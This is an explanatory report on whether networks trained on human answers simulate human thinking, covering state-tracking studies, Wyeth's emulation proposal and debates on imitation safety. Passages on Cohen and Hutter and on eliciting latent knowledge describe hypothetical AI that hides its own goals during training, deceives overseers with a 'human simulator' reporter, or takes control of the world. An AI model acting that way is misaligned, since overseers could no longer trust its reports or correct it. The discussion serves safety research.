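# Whether models trained on human answers learn to simulate human thinking

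## What it would mean for a network to simulate human thinking

Imitation learning is the training of a model to predict or reproduce what a person, or another agent, says or does in a given situation. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, start out by learning to continue text that people wrote. Other networks learn from chess moves, choices in psychology experiments or recordings of driving. A network that does this well gives the answers a person would give, but it is much less clear whether it reaches them through steps like the person's. This matters to psychologists who use such networks as models of the mind, and to AI safety researchers who hope to emulate a person by training a model to predict one.

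### How a network learns from human answers

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic, and the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are its weights. To train one on human answers, engineers feed in the circumstances *x* in which a person answered, and the network assigns a probability to every possible answer. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the person's actual answer *y* more probable, and repeats this over the whole collection. Training reduces the average of −log *p*(*y* | *x*), a penalty for assigning low probability to people's actual answers. When the answers are actions, researchers call this behavioural cloning. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes it as training a model to predict an expert's actions from observations, without accounting for what caused what.

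The penalty depends only on the output, so two networks that assign the same probabilities to the same answers get the same penalty, even if they compute them differently. If training produces human-like steps, it does so because those steps were an easy way for that kind of network to produce the answers, given that data.

Training data vary in how much they show of the steps behind an answer. A record of choices or chess moves contains only answers. Other datasets pair answers with written reasoning. In *Thought Cloning* (2023), each training example combines an observation, a sentence of thought and an action, and the system learns to write the sentence first and then use it to choose the action. A network can copy the intermediate steps in such data, but only those that somebody put into words. Language models learn mostly from ordinary human text, which *Reasoning to Learn from Latent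 Thoughts* (2025) treats as a compressed product of thinking that usually omits the reasoning behind a claim. A textbook proof includes the kind of steps that a newspaper's verdict on a budget mostly leaves out, and false starts rarely appear in either.

Leading language models are also trained with reinforcement learning. The model produces attempts, a checker or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely, whether or not they resemble anything a person wrote. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained with hard questions and a reliable verifier instead of large-scale human annotation. Its forerunner, R1-Zero, was rewarded only for accuracy and format, and it began to write "wait" and then reconsider. That looks like a person's second thoughts, but nobody had supplied worked examples of it at that stage. The survey *Reinforcement Learning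 for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that R1-Zero also mixed languages and wrote text that was hard to read. R1-Zero does not show what reward does without imitation, because it started from a base model that had already been pre-trained, as *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) explains. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, likewise credits pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment work together. The abilities of such models are therefore not evidence about what imitation alone produces.

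A language model also has two places where it could carry out steps, within a forward pass and in the text it writes. A forward pass is a single run of the input through all the model's layers, and it yields one token, which is a word or part of a word. The number of layers is fixed, which limits how many operations can follow one another within a pass. A model can get past this limit by writing a chain of thought, intermediate reasoning that it produces before its answer and can read back on later passes. According to *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), these written steps give a transformer, the design behind most current language models, additional sequential computation. Human-like steps in one place would not show that the model takes human-like steps in the other.

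### The clerk

Suppose a clerk keeps the balance of an account that starts at zero. He goes down a list of entries, adding each deposit and subtracting each withdrawal unless it is larger than the balance. On the list +5, −3, +4, his balance runs 5, 2, 6. On the list +5, −8, +4, −3, it runs 5, 5, 9, 6, because he refuses the withdrawal of 8. A network trained on many lists and the clerk's final balances could learn to match his answers in quite different ways.

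The network could simulate him. A network *simulates* the process that produced the answers if the intermediate states of its internal computation correspond to those of that process and change in a corresponding way. On the longer list, something in the network would represent the balance 5, then 5 again, then 9, then 6, and the network would compute each balance from the previous balance and the next entry.

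Or it could find a *parallel solution*, which reaches the same results as a step-by-step process in fewer sequential steps and without passing through the same intermediate states. It does this by working out how groups of entries would change any starting balance, then combining those rules. The pair +5, −8 becomes "take off 3 if the balance is at least 3, otherwise add 5". The pair +4, −3 becomes "add 1". Together they make "take off 2 if the balance is at least 3, otherwise add 6", which gives 6 from a balance of zero. Four entries need two rounds of combining and a thousand need ten, although the combined rules can grow long. The method is exact for every list, but it never computes the clerk's intermediate balance of 9. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found procedures of this kind in language models trained to follow objects through a series of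 rearrangements, and found no evidence of step-by-step simulation.

The simplest method a network could learn is a *surface shortcut*, a rule that relies on cues that correlate with the right answer in the training data and fails when that correlation breaks. For the clerk's lists, the obvious shortcut is the plain sum.

| | Answer to +5, −3, +4 | Answer to +5, −8, +4, −3 | On the way to the second answer |
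|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 6 | 6 | balances of 5, 5, 9, 6 |
| Parallel solution | 6 | 6 | two rules for pairs of entries, then one rule for all four |
| Surface shortcut (plain sum) | 6 | −2 | addition, with no check for refusals |

The clerk's balance exceeds the plain sum by exactly the total of the withdrawals he refused, so the two agree on every list without a refusal, including the first. If one list in a hundred includes a refused withdrawal, a network that computes the plain sum will match the clerk on 99 lists in 100, both in training and on new lists of the same sort. The harder list rules out only the plain sum, and no list of answers can distinguish the simulation from the parallel solution, because both are always right.

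Some technical papers, including *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, also use "shortcut" for parallel solutions. This usage hides a difference that matters a lot here, since the pairwise method doesn't depend on any correlation in the data. Real networks may also combine methods. In one of the two mechanisms that Li and colleagues identified, the network first uses an easily computed feature to rule out some possible answers, then decides among the rest by combining rearrangements in groups.

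### The level at which the match has to hold

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed that any information-processing system can be studied at three levels. The computational level describes the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level describes its representations and procedures, and the implementation level describes how these are physically realised. Ku, Campbell and colleagues apply this scheme to language models in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025). In this report, the claim that a network simulates human thinking is about the algorithmic level. A network could match a person's reasoning steps without having counterparts of their neurons or hardware that resembles a brain.

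Simulation, as defined here, falls between two older terms, weak and strong equivalence. The textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* calls two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. Its example is ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned people's sentences into templates for its replies. Some of them were very hard to convince that they weren't talking to a human. Strong equivalence also requires the same algorithm and the same basic operations underneath. Simulation requires the same algorithm but not the same basic operations.

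The clerk's algorithm can also be described at different levels of detail. One description says that he compares and then subtracts, while a more detailed one includes how he carries digits, and a network might fit the first but not the second. If the description included only the list and the final figure, every accurate network would count as a simulation, and the word would be useless. A claim of simulation therefore has to name the intermediate states it is about. We know the clerk's because the example stipulates them. For a person choosing between two gambles, there are only rival theories of the steps, and better tools for looking inside networks won't settle which theory is right about the person.

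### Four tests

Out-of-distribution questions, which differ from the training examples in some stated respect such as length, wording or type of task, can expose a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, which it could have done by judging shape, counting white pixels or noting position. When the positions changed, its accuracy fell to chance, so it had been using position. Lists full of overdrafts would similarly test the network that imitates the clerk. Passing such a test rules out only shortcuts that depend on what the test varied, and a parallel solution would pass as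 easily as a simulation. Failing doesn't settle the question either, because a network might track balances faithfully for twenty entries and then run out of layers, and a human clerk would probably make a mistake somewhere in a list of a thousand.

Telling a simulation from a parallel solution usually requires examining the network's internal activity. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a quantity such as the balance after each entry from that activity. If a probe recovers the 9 after the third entry, the information is present. But *Probing Classifiers* (2021) and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) both warn that a model doesn't necessarily use a property that a probe can read.

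Researchers therefore pair probes with causal interventions, in which they change the network's internal activity and check whether the output changes as it would under a proposed mechanism. In the longer list, for example, they could overwrite the activity that seems to encode the 9 with activity from another list whose balance at that point is 2. A network that simulates the clerk should then refuse the last withdrawal, of 3, and answer 2. A network that keeps a running total without checking it would answer −1. The pairwise solution doesn't use a balance after the third entry, so its answer should stay at 6. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the general theory of such swaps, known as interchange interventions. The proportion of swaps that have the predicted effect, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, measures how closely the network implements the proposed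 process. Simulation is therefore a matter of degree.

An intervention may leave some of the targeted information behind or damage other properties. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) reviews both problems. Null results can also be hard to interpret. In one pathway of a model named BAGEL, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that a probe was informative but none of the interventions had a spatially selective effect. The paper interprets this to mean that the information was present but entangled with the model's general capacity. A null result on the clerk's balance would leave similar doubt about whether the model represented it.

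In a closed-loop run, the model's outputs become its later inputs, so its errors can accumulate. Suppose the clerk's imitator receives its own last balance along with each new entry. If it writes 9 where the balance should be 6, it will pay out a later request for 8 that the clerk would have refused. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) retells the classic driving example of a characteristic weakness of imitators in such runs. A network learns from recordings in which the dashboard is visible. The brake indicator lights up when the driver brakes, so "brake if the light is on" predicts the next action in the recordings very well. But a network with that rule has no cue to start braking when it controls the car. An imitator with more information can therefore perform worse, as de Haan and colleagues demonstrated in several control tasks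 and in realistic driving settings.

A chain of thought is a closed loop too, since the model reads back what it wrote. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* tested ten models on documents that each described 1,000 events in a series of room swaps. Three models solved all five documents by reasoning alone, and five solved at most one. Long accurate runs are good evidence that errors stay rare or get corrected, but poor evidence that the model reasons as a person would, since a spreadsheet would do better at this task than any person.

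The remaining test compares where the model and a person spend effort or make mistakes. It comes from psychologists, who can rarely look directly inside what they study. In Saul Sternberg's memory experiments of the 1960s, people memorised a short list and then judged whether a new item had been on it. If they stopped searching at the first match, their response times would rise half as steeply with list length for items on the list as for items off it. Their times instead fitted a search through the whole list, so the timing gave evidence about the procedure that the answers alone did not. A standard language model goes through the same layers for easy and hard questions within one forward pass, so researchers have to use the length of its chain of thought or its error rate in place of response time.

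When GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time if the answer was 29. Ku and colleagues attribute this to 30 being more common in written text. A person counting one letter at a time would probably not show such a large gap, so the result is strong evidence that GPT-4 was not simulating such a person on this task. Making the same errors as people is weaker evidence of simulation than it may seem, because a network trained to predict human answers is rewarded for reproducing human mistakes. On familiar questions, shared mistakes are no stronger evidence than other matching answers. Shared mistakes on unfamiliar questions are better evidence, as are similarities in something the training data never recorded, such as how long people took to answer.

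## The proposal to emulate a person by learning to predict them

A mind upload would be a program that runs a copy of one person's mind, made by scanning their brain in enough detail. Nobody can do this for a human brain. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, proposes to reach the same result by imitation learning, which would mean training a network on records of one person's behaviour. The proposal addresses AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue what their users want. An accurate copy of someone would already have that person's values, so nobody would need to spell them out. The copy could also run faster than the original as computers improved.

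### Why a simulation would carry over

Wyeth hopes that a network trained to imitate a person will come to simulate them, because that is a natural way to get the predictions right. A person uses the same brain for unfamiliar tasks as for familiar ones, so a network that simulates that brain should keep matching the person in situations that never came up in training, where one that relies on a surface shortcut might fail.

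A simulation of a person will also predict them in new situations if it is broad enough. A network that tracks the clerk's balances will cope with lists full of overdrafts, but it has no basis for predicting what he will do when a customer offers him a bribe, because it simulates only his bookkeeping. Wyeth needs a simulation of everything in the person that might matter later, including parts that the recorded behaviour barely reveals, and the training penalty does not directly train the network to get those parts right.

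Wyeth requires the imitation to stay faithful out of distribution and over long runs, not only to be accurate on the training data. Long runs are a problem because people learn, so an emulation that ran for a year would have to change roughly as the person would have. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, doubts that pure imitation can produce a system that keeps learning like this. Wyeth sets this problem aside in his main argument, then calls for a theory of how networks could learn to imitate a learner.

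Wyeth's claim is also more modest than the title suggests. He says that some safe algorithm of this kind should exist, not that a straightforward attempt would work. In a note added to the top of the essay, he says the biggest obstacle is making sure that the network has to model only the person. For example, if someone stops typing because the phone rings and the recording doesn't include the phone, the network can predict the pause only by predicting phone calls, so it ends up modeling part of the outside world. Wyeth would therefore train it in a very carefully constructed environment, and he isn't sure how difficult that would be. He also expects pure imitation to use computing power less efficiently than the usual method of pre-training a huge model and then applying reinforcement learning.

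### Predicting a person and being one

The main objection, which Wyeth himself discusses, is that predicting a person can be harder than being that person. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) makes this argument about GPTs, the language models behind ChatGPT, in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. An actress who knew you well enough to guess which mistakes you would make could play you perfectly. She wouldn't have to be as error-prone as you, and she would probably have to be cleverer.

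One of his examples uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters that looks random. Computing a good hash takes a tiny fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown text from its hash except by guessing texts and checking them. A writer can easily pick twenty letters at random, compute their hash, and print the hash followed by the letters. A predictor that has read the hash has, in principle, enough information to name the letters, since almost certainly only one twenty-letter string fits. But there are 26²⁰ possible strings, about 2 × 10²⁸, and a machine that checked a trillion of them every second would need about 600 million years to check them all. A predictor that can't invert the hash has to give each letter a probability of 1/26. Its penalty for the twenty letters is 20 × log 26, or about 65 with natural logarithms, whereas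 a predictor that could invert the hash would have a penalty close to zero.

A commenter on the essay explains how this affects a network in training. A program that only had to produce realistic documents could copy the writer's routine: pick some letters, compute their hash, and print the hash followed by the letters. A trained language model will instead print a random-looking hash followed by unrelated letters. Training doesn't reward the writer's routine, because the letters the model picks are almost never the ones in the recorded document. The example only works if the letters are hard to guess. If the writer always chose from ten proverbs, the predictor could hash all ten and find the one that matched.

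Printing a result before the values it was computed from can be a problem even for a program that isn't trying to match a particular person. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) discusses programs that print one token at a time and keep nothing between steps except the text so far. Such a program can't produce a number followed by its prime factors unless factoring is easy. A person can avoid this problem by choosing the primes first, multiplying them, and remembering them while writing down the product. A language model with a private chain of thought could do the same, which would help it write such lists but not predict lists written by someone else.

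These examples reflect the difference between producing a sample and assigning a probability. A sample is one answer the person might have given, but training requires a probability for the answer they did give. A perfect simulator of a slightly unpredictable person can produce a sample in a single run. If its reply differs from the recorded one, though, we learn almost nothing about how good the simulator is, because the person might have written either. To estimate how likely the recorded reply was, we could run the simulator many times and count how often that reply appears. If the person would write exactly that reply one time in a million, we would need millions of runs for a decent estimate.

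Language models break the problem into single tokens. The probability of a three-token text is *p*(*x*₁) × *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × *p*(*x*₃ | *x*₁*x*₂), the chance of the first token times the chance of each later token given those before it. This leaves fewer possibilities to count at each step, but every step after the first depends on what the person has already written. The person knows what they had in mind, but the predictor has to infer it from the words. If we had only a simulator, we would have to start it from the beginning, discard every run that departed from the recorded text, and look at what the remaining runs did next. Unless the text was very short, almost no runs would remain. The formula holds for any distribution, as *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* points out, but it doesn't show how much computation each probability takes.

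The same gap appears inside language models. A model can write a ten-token text in ten passes. But to compute the exact probability that the text ends in "love", an example from *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025), we would have to add up the probabilities of every ten-token text with that ending. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 2 × 10⁴² such texts. Sampling gives a fair estimate if the ending is common and a poor one if it is rare.

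Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do, since their task is different from being a human and harder. Wyeth accepts this argument and takes it to mean that training might produce an optimiser inside the network, a component that searches for ways to predict well and is smarter than the person being emulated. He calls it the "alien actress". It might have no aims beyond prediction, but it would not be guaranteed to keep behaving like the person in new situations.

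Yudkowsky's conclusion is too strong, though, and one of the commenters on his essay gives good reasons for doubting it.

We can infer little about what a network with limited resources will learn from how hard its task would be to do perfectly. No feasible predictor could anticipate random human errors, but the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to emulate the process that leads to it. Yudkowsky replied that he was targeting the belief that a system trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. His examples refute that belief. They show much less about how networks work inside, because every feasible network receives the same penalty on the twenty letters, whatever its method. Extra ability helps where more computation improves the guess, for instance in working out from a few lines who is writing. A network could well learn to do that and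 also learn something like the writer's own steps.

### Determinism and old brain data

Wyeth replies that the gap closes for a deterministic agent, one that can do only one thing in a given situation. A single run of an accurate simulator then produces the only possible action, which has probability 1. The clerk is deterministic in this way, so anyone who can do his sums can also predict him. Wyeth therefore suggests that when prediction is nearly perfect, a simulation might be at no disadvantage against an alien actress.

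For this to work, the network's input has to determine the action. The state of the writer's brain might completely determine the next twenty letters, but that doesn't help a predictor that sees only the page. Strict determinism isn't necessary, though. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) deals with programs that turn a random number, called a seed, into a text in an orderly way, so that all the seeds leading to a given opening lie in one unbroken range. The probability of the opening is the share of all seeds that fall in that range. There is little reason to think that people produce words in such an orderly way.

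Closing the gap also removes only one obstacle. If simulation takes no more computation than prediction, there is less reason to expect the network to learn something smarter than the person, but a parallel solution or a shortcut may still be easier to learn. For example, the clerk is deterministic, but a network could still imitate him with the pairwise method.

To bring a real person closer to the deterministic case, Wyeth would give the network rich recordings of their brain activity and other bodily signals. He recognizes that signals traveling to the fingers reveal the next keystroke, so the network could learn to detect a choice the person has already made. He would therefore increase the delay in the recordings as training went on. If the data were ten seconds old, for example, the network would have to work out what happened in the person's mind during those ten seconds. One way to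 do that is to carry the person's state forward step by step.

Recent recordings make the person's action nearly certain but leave the network little to simulate. Older recordings leave more to simulate, but the action is less certain because chance events in the brain and new things the person sees and hears can affect it. The network would also need a record of everything that reached the person after the recording, or it would have to predict the outside world, which is the obstacle in Wyeth's note. There may be a range of delays in which simulation is the easiest method to learn, and a network that learned it there might keep using it as the data grew older. Wyeth gives no experiment that bears on this. Networks fitted to individual people's choices don't test it, since they learn from much less detailed records.

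A finished emulation would have no living brain to read from, so it would have to run on states it had computed itself. Its errors could accumulate, as they can in any closed-loop run.

### The human simulator

Wyeth wants the network to model the person. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case in which that would be a failure. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part, the predictor, takes camera footage and a possible series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system searches for plans whose footage they would like. Some of these plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, leaving footage that looks fine. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor would presumably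 have to represent the swap or the tampering somewhere in its internal activity.

Engineers could add a second output, the reporter, that uses that activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on simple cases where people can be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's own representation of the vault into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions. The two reporters agree when the diamond is plainly there or plainly gone. If a perfect fake sits on the pedestal, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

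Training therefore does not favour the direct translator, and it favours the human simulator if the people who label the footage make mistakes.

If the predictor is large enough, a penalty on complexity favours the human simulator over the direct translator. The simulator has to contain a model of how people reason about the world, and that model stays the same size however large the predictor is. The translator needs a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones, which can start out smaller but grows with the predictor. For example, a fairly short rule can count the people in a room if the predictor represents the room as solid bodies, but the rule gets longer if the predictor represents it as molecules, and longer still for atoms or fields.

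Favoring reporters that need less computing time gives the direct translator a better chance. The human simulator has to work through the human's model of the world to answer even one question, while the translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. This advantage can also disappear. In a predictor with 10¹³ variables, even looking up an answer might mean combining a great many of them, and human-style reasoning might take little computation on the training questions. Harder questions would require more computation from the simulator, but they would help only if the translator could answer them, and both reporters might fail on a question about an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out a set of questions on which the translator would reliably need less computation, and they left this for further research.

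Their argument shows that a human simulator is possible, but not that it is likely. They want training methods that work in the worst case, so they reject a method if they can tell one coherent story of how it fails. Their story assumes that both the predictor and the human reason with explicit networks of probabilities, which they say is simpler than any real system would be. A reporter could also fail in the way they fear without simulating a person's steps. For example, a reporter that followed the crude rule "say yes if a diamond is visible" would also say yes when shown the fake.

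This gives Wyeth's proposal only limited support. As he hopes, training on human judgements rewards whatever reproduces them. But the diamond case creates pressure to model what people conclude from camera footage, which is much less than a model of a person. That pressure also comes partly from a huge predictor that is hard to translate, and Wyeth's network would start without one.

### Whether a good imitator would be safe

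Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend the safety of imitation without assuming that the imitator simulates human thinking. They argue that no human has gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. A program that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, whereas an advanced imitator should imitate people well. The argument concerns only behaviour, so it would also apply to a network that used parallel solutions throughout.

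The proposal depends on the imitation staying accurate in situations that no training record covers. Nobody has observed how people behave when they think a thousand times faster than everyone around them, or when they could take control of the world if they chose. No one in history has taken control of the world, but that may be more because people lacked the ability than because they showed restraint.

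Most of the objections that Cohen and Hutter answer involve a planner inside the network with its own goals, much like the alien actress. Yudkowsky has argued that an imitator able to simulate human planning must contain a planning ability, which would find that controlling people best serves its goals. Cohen and Hutter reply that imitation requires only the slightly lazy planning that humans do, and that computing a plan is different from carrying it out. For example, part of a network might compute which emails someone would send to get computers manufactured, but no factory would start making them unless the emails were sent.

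Cohen and Hutter also address a more elaborate objection, which they trace to Hubinger and colleagues, in which a planner imitates people faithfully during training so that it can pursue its own goals later. They answer that throughout training, this planner would only approve the output of whatever part of the network does the imitating. They write that a rock could do that job, so training should put the planner's share of the network to better use.

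They also discuss David Krueger's suggestion that a network might learn "achieve this goal as well as possible" because it is a simpler rule than "achieve it as a human would". They answer that people's recorded behaviour never includes taking over the world to make sure they achieve a goal, so the data count against the simpler rule. In the forum discussion *Just Imitate Humans?*, Krueger called a version of this answer very good, but worried that a network might learn to plan in general before it learned the limits and habits of human planning, and could be dangerous in between. An ideal predictor that checked every hypothesis against all the data would not go through this dangerous period, but nobody trains networks that way.

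Wyeth disagrees with Cohen and Hutter on similar grounds. He suspects that imitation with massive neural networks is not safe by default, and that researchers would first have to solve the problem of unwanted goals arising inside the networks. The strongest formal guarantee is in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, where Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) prove that if an event would be unlikely with the human in charge, there is a limit on how likely it can be with the imitator in charge. Their setting is more favourable than that of an emulation running alone at high speed, because their imitator can ask the human what to do, although it needs to ask less and less often.

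Wyeth notes that Cohen has since become more pessimistic about how imitators generalise, apparently referring to Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025). *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* examines a common safeguard in reinforcement learning, a penalty that keeps the trained system close to a model that only predicts. If that model is an idealised learner's best guess at how a trusted agent would act, the penalty does not reliably control an advanced system. The problem arises when an imitator is further trained on rewards, as leading language models are, and does not affect pure imitation.

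As a precaution, Wyeth would train the imitator from scratch. A fine-tuned huge language model might start out much smarter than the person it was meant to copy, and he thinks it unlikely to generalise as that person would. When a reader described making approximate copies of people by giving a language model a very long prompt about them, Wyeth replied that prompting would have the same weakness, but worse.

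## Transformers trained on step-by-step processes that are fully known

Nobody knows for certain which steps people take to reach an answer, so some researchers train networks on the answers of a simple machine whose steps they defined. If training on answers tends to teach a network the steps that produced them, it should do so here, and researchers can check because they know exactly which intermediate states to look for inside the network.

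The machine is usually a finite-state automaton, which is always in one of a fixed number of states. It takes inputs one at a time, and a table gives the next state for each combination of current state and input. In symbols, *q*ₜ = δ(*q*ₜ₋₁, *σ*ₜ), where *q*ₜ is the state after *t* inputs, *σ*ₜ is the latest input and δ is the table. The clerk would be a finite-state automaton if he dealt in whole pounds and the bank capped the balance.

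### How a few layers can replace many steps

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied how transformers handle such a machine. A recurrent network takes in one input at a time and updates an internal state, so it can copy the machine directly. A transformer processes all the inputs at once, and only its layers run one after another. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position in the sequence draw on earlier positions, and a small network then transforms the result at each position separately. A transformer would need about *T* layers to go through *T* inputs one by one, but most have far fewer layers than inputs. Liu and colleagues call any solution whose number of layers grows more slowly than *T* a "shortcut", which includes what is called a parallel solution here.

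They prove that such a solution exists for every finite-state automaton. The pairwise method for the clerk's lists works for all of them, with the rounds of combining spread over successive layers. Automata with more states need wider layers, because a combined rule must cover every possible starting state.

The simplest example is parity, where the machine tracks whether the number of 1s is even or odd. On the string 101101, its states run odd, odd, even, odd, odd, even. Under the pairwise method, the pairs 10, 11 and 01 become "switch", "stay" and "switch". The first two combine into "switch", and adding the third gives "stay", so the answer is even. A transformer can also do this in a single layer. Attention adds up the whole string at once, which gives 4, a count that doesn't correspond to any state of the original machine. The small network then only has to determine that 4 is even.

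Shuffled cups can also be tracked all at once, though this looks harder. Suppose cups A, B and C stand in places 1, 2 and 3, and someone swaps the first two, the last two, the first two again and the last two again. The order becomes BAC, BCA, CBA and then CAB. Each pair of swaps moves the first cup to the end, and doing that twice gives CAB. There is also a formula. Every swap leaves one place untouched, and a cup's old place, its new place and the untouched place add up to a multiple of 3. If the untouched places in four swaps are *k*₁ to *k*₄, a cup that starts in place *p* ends in place *p* + *k*₁ − *k*₂ + *k*₃ − *k*₄, plus or minus a multiple of 3. Here the untouched places are 3, 1, 3 and 1, so cup A ends at 1 + 3 − 1 + 3 − 1 = 5, which means place 2. A longer game makes the sum longer but doesn't add stages to the calculation.

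Liu and colleagues show that a large class of automata can be handled in a similar way. They use a 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes to break automata into simple parts, much as a number is factorised into primes. For this class, the parts are counters that wrap around, like the one that counts places in threes, and memory cells that an input can overwrite. A single layer can handle either kind of part, and the total number of layers depends on the automaton, not on the length of the input. The class excludes automata that can produce every rearrangement of five objects. These need more layers as the input gets longer, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

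A two-layer transformer can track the balance kept by a clerk who refuses any entry that would take it below zero or above a cap, provided every entry is +1 or −1. This holds for any cap. The network finds the last time the balance was at zero or at the cap, then adds the entries since then to that balance. The clerk must have accepted all of those entries, because he can only refuse one when the balance is at a limit.

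### What training finds

These proofs leave open whether training would find such solutions. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with between 1 and 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 inputs and asking for the state after every input. Training used at most a million sequences, far too few for the networks to memorise the answers. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs got more than 99% of the answers right on new sequences of the same kind. Many runs were unstable, and some lost accuracy as training went on. With at most 16 layers, none of the networks could have used a separate layer for each of the 100 steps. Liu and colleagues don't claim that the networks learned the exact constructions in their proofs, but on the task resembling the capped account, they found attention patterns that picked out the most recent boundary.

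The same networks did much worse out of distribution. In the parity training data, 1s and 0s were equally likely. When Liu and colleagues changed the proportion of 1s, accuracy fell and varied with the number of 1s in the string. Their explanation is that the network counts the 1s and must have learned, for each total, whether it is even. A random string of 100 digits has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of containing 80 or more 1s, so a million training strings would almost certainly include none. A network that has learned the right answer for every total up to 70 can therefore be almost perfect on the training distribution but have no basis for an answer at 80. This means a method that is exact in principle can fail in the same way as a surface shortcut if the network has learned only part of it.

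Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Randomly shifting the position labels during training or removing them helped, but neither fixed the problem. Training the transformer to write out each state before the next, combined with biasing its attention towards recent text, did fix it. The transformer then kept perfect accuracy on longer strings and on strings with unusual proportions of 1s, as a recurrent network did. It could therefore learn the step-by-step method, but it needed these changes to do so.

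Records of human behaviour are less complete than these training sets, which gave the state after every input. Liu and colleagues found that giving only part of each state, such as the position of one object out of five, did little harm. But as they hid more of the states entirely, the transformers could fail to find a good solution, while the recurrent network was hardly affected.

### Two mechanisms for the same answers

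Li and colleagues looked more closely at how language models track shuffled objects. They trained models to give the arrangement of three or five objects after each step in a sequence of up to 100 rearrangements. A probe will find every intermediate arrangement somewhere in such a model, because the model has to output each one. To simulate the process, the model would also have to compute each arrangement from the previous one.

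To test this, the researchers changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, which changed the final answer. They then ran the model on the changed sequence while restoring its original activity over an opening stretch of positions, one layer at a time, to see when the original answer came back. With each layer, the stretch they had to restore would grow by one position if the model took one step per layer, or roughly double if it combined rearrangements in groups. It roughly doubled, and probes also showed that deeper layers held the right arrangement for exponentially longer sequences.

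Some models did this for the whole arrangement. Others first computed the arrangement's parity, which is whether an odd or even number of swaps would produce it. In these models, some attention heads (the units that carry out attention) attended almost exclusively to the odd rearrangements. Three of the six possible arrangements of three objects are even and three are odd, so a model that had computed only the parity would give the right one a probability of one third. A probe found about that probability by around the second layer. When Li and colleagues restored the original activity only after the layers that computed parity, the model's answer had the wrong parity, so the model was using the parity it had computed. These models worked out the rest of the answer by combining rearrangements in groups, as the other models did.

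The lack of step-by-step simulation in these models is limited evidence about what training favours. Pythia-160M, the model in most of Li and colleagues' experiments, has twelve layers, too few to take 100 steps one layer at a time. They also caution that their tests can rule out a mechanism but can't fully establish one.

Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the length of their training sequences, then got worse abruptly. Models that combined whole arrangements generally handled longer sequences before their accuracy fell below 98%, the threshold Li and colleagues used. In models that started with parity, the parity stayed accurate on longer sequences than the full arrangement did, so the failure was in the grouping. The difference between the two kinds appeared early in an experiment that lengthened the training sequences in stages. When all five models had mastered 25 rearrangements,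 only those that combined whole arrangements could already handle 50.

Two runs could end up with different mechanisms even if they differed only in the order of the training examples. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the two mechanisms. Pythia models usually combined whole arrangements if they had been pre-trained on text and usually started with parity if they hadn't, and model size made little difference. Li and colleagues could also influence which mechanism a model learned. Models that first learned to predict parity went on to use it, and models that first learned to predict artificial documents with recurring topics always learned the other mechanism.

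In MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025), Belinda Li suggests working with the methods transformers naturally use instead of imposing a human-like sequence on them. For example, extra layers would let them combine longer sequences. This is sensible advice if the goal is correct answers, but a model meant to emulate a person could make better predictions without its steps becoming any more like the person's.

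### Arithmetic with the steps in order and out of order

A transformer can learn to work through a problem step by step within a single forward pass if it has enough layers and the steps are presented in a convenient order. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a twelve-layer GPT-2 from scratch on short chains of sums such as *a* = 4 + 6, *d* = *a* + 5, *c* = 1 + *d*, and asked for the last value. All results were remainders after division by 23, which kept the numbers small. The training problems had one to five steps, always listed in the order of calculation, and the model had to answer without writing out the intermediate steps. It got 100% of new problems right at those lengths, 99% with six steps and nearly 90% with seven.

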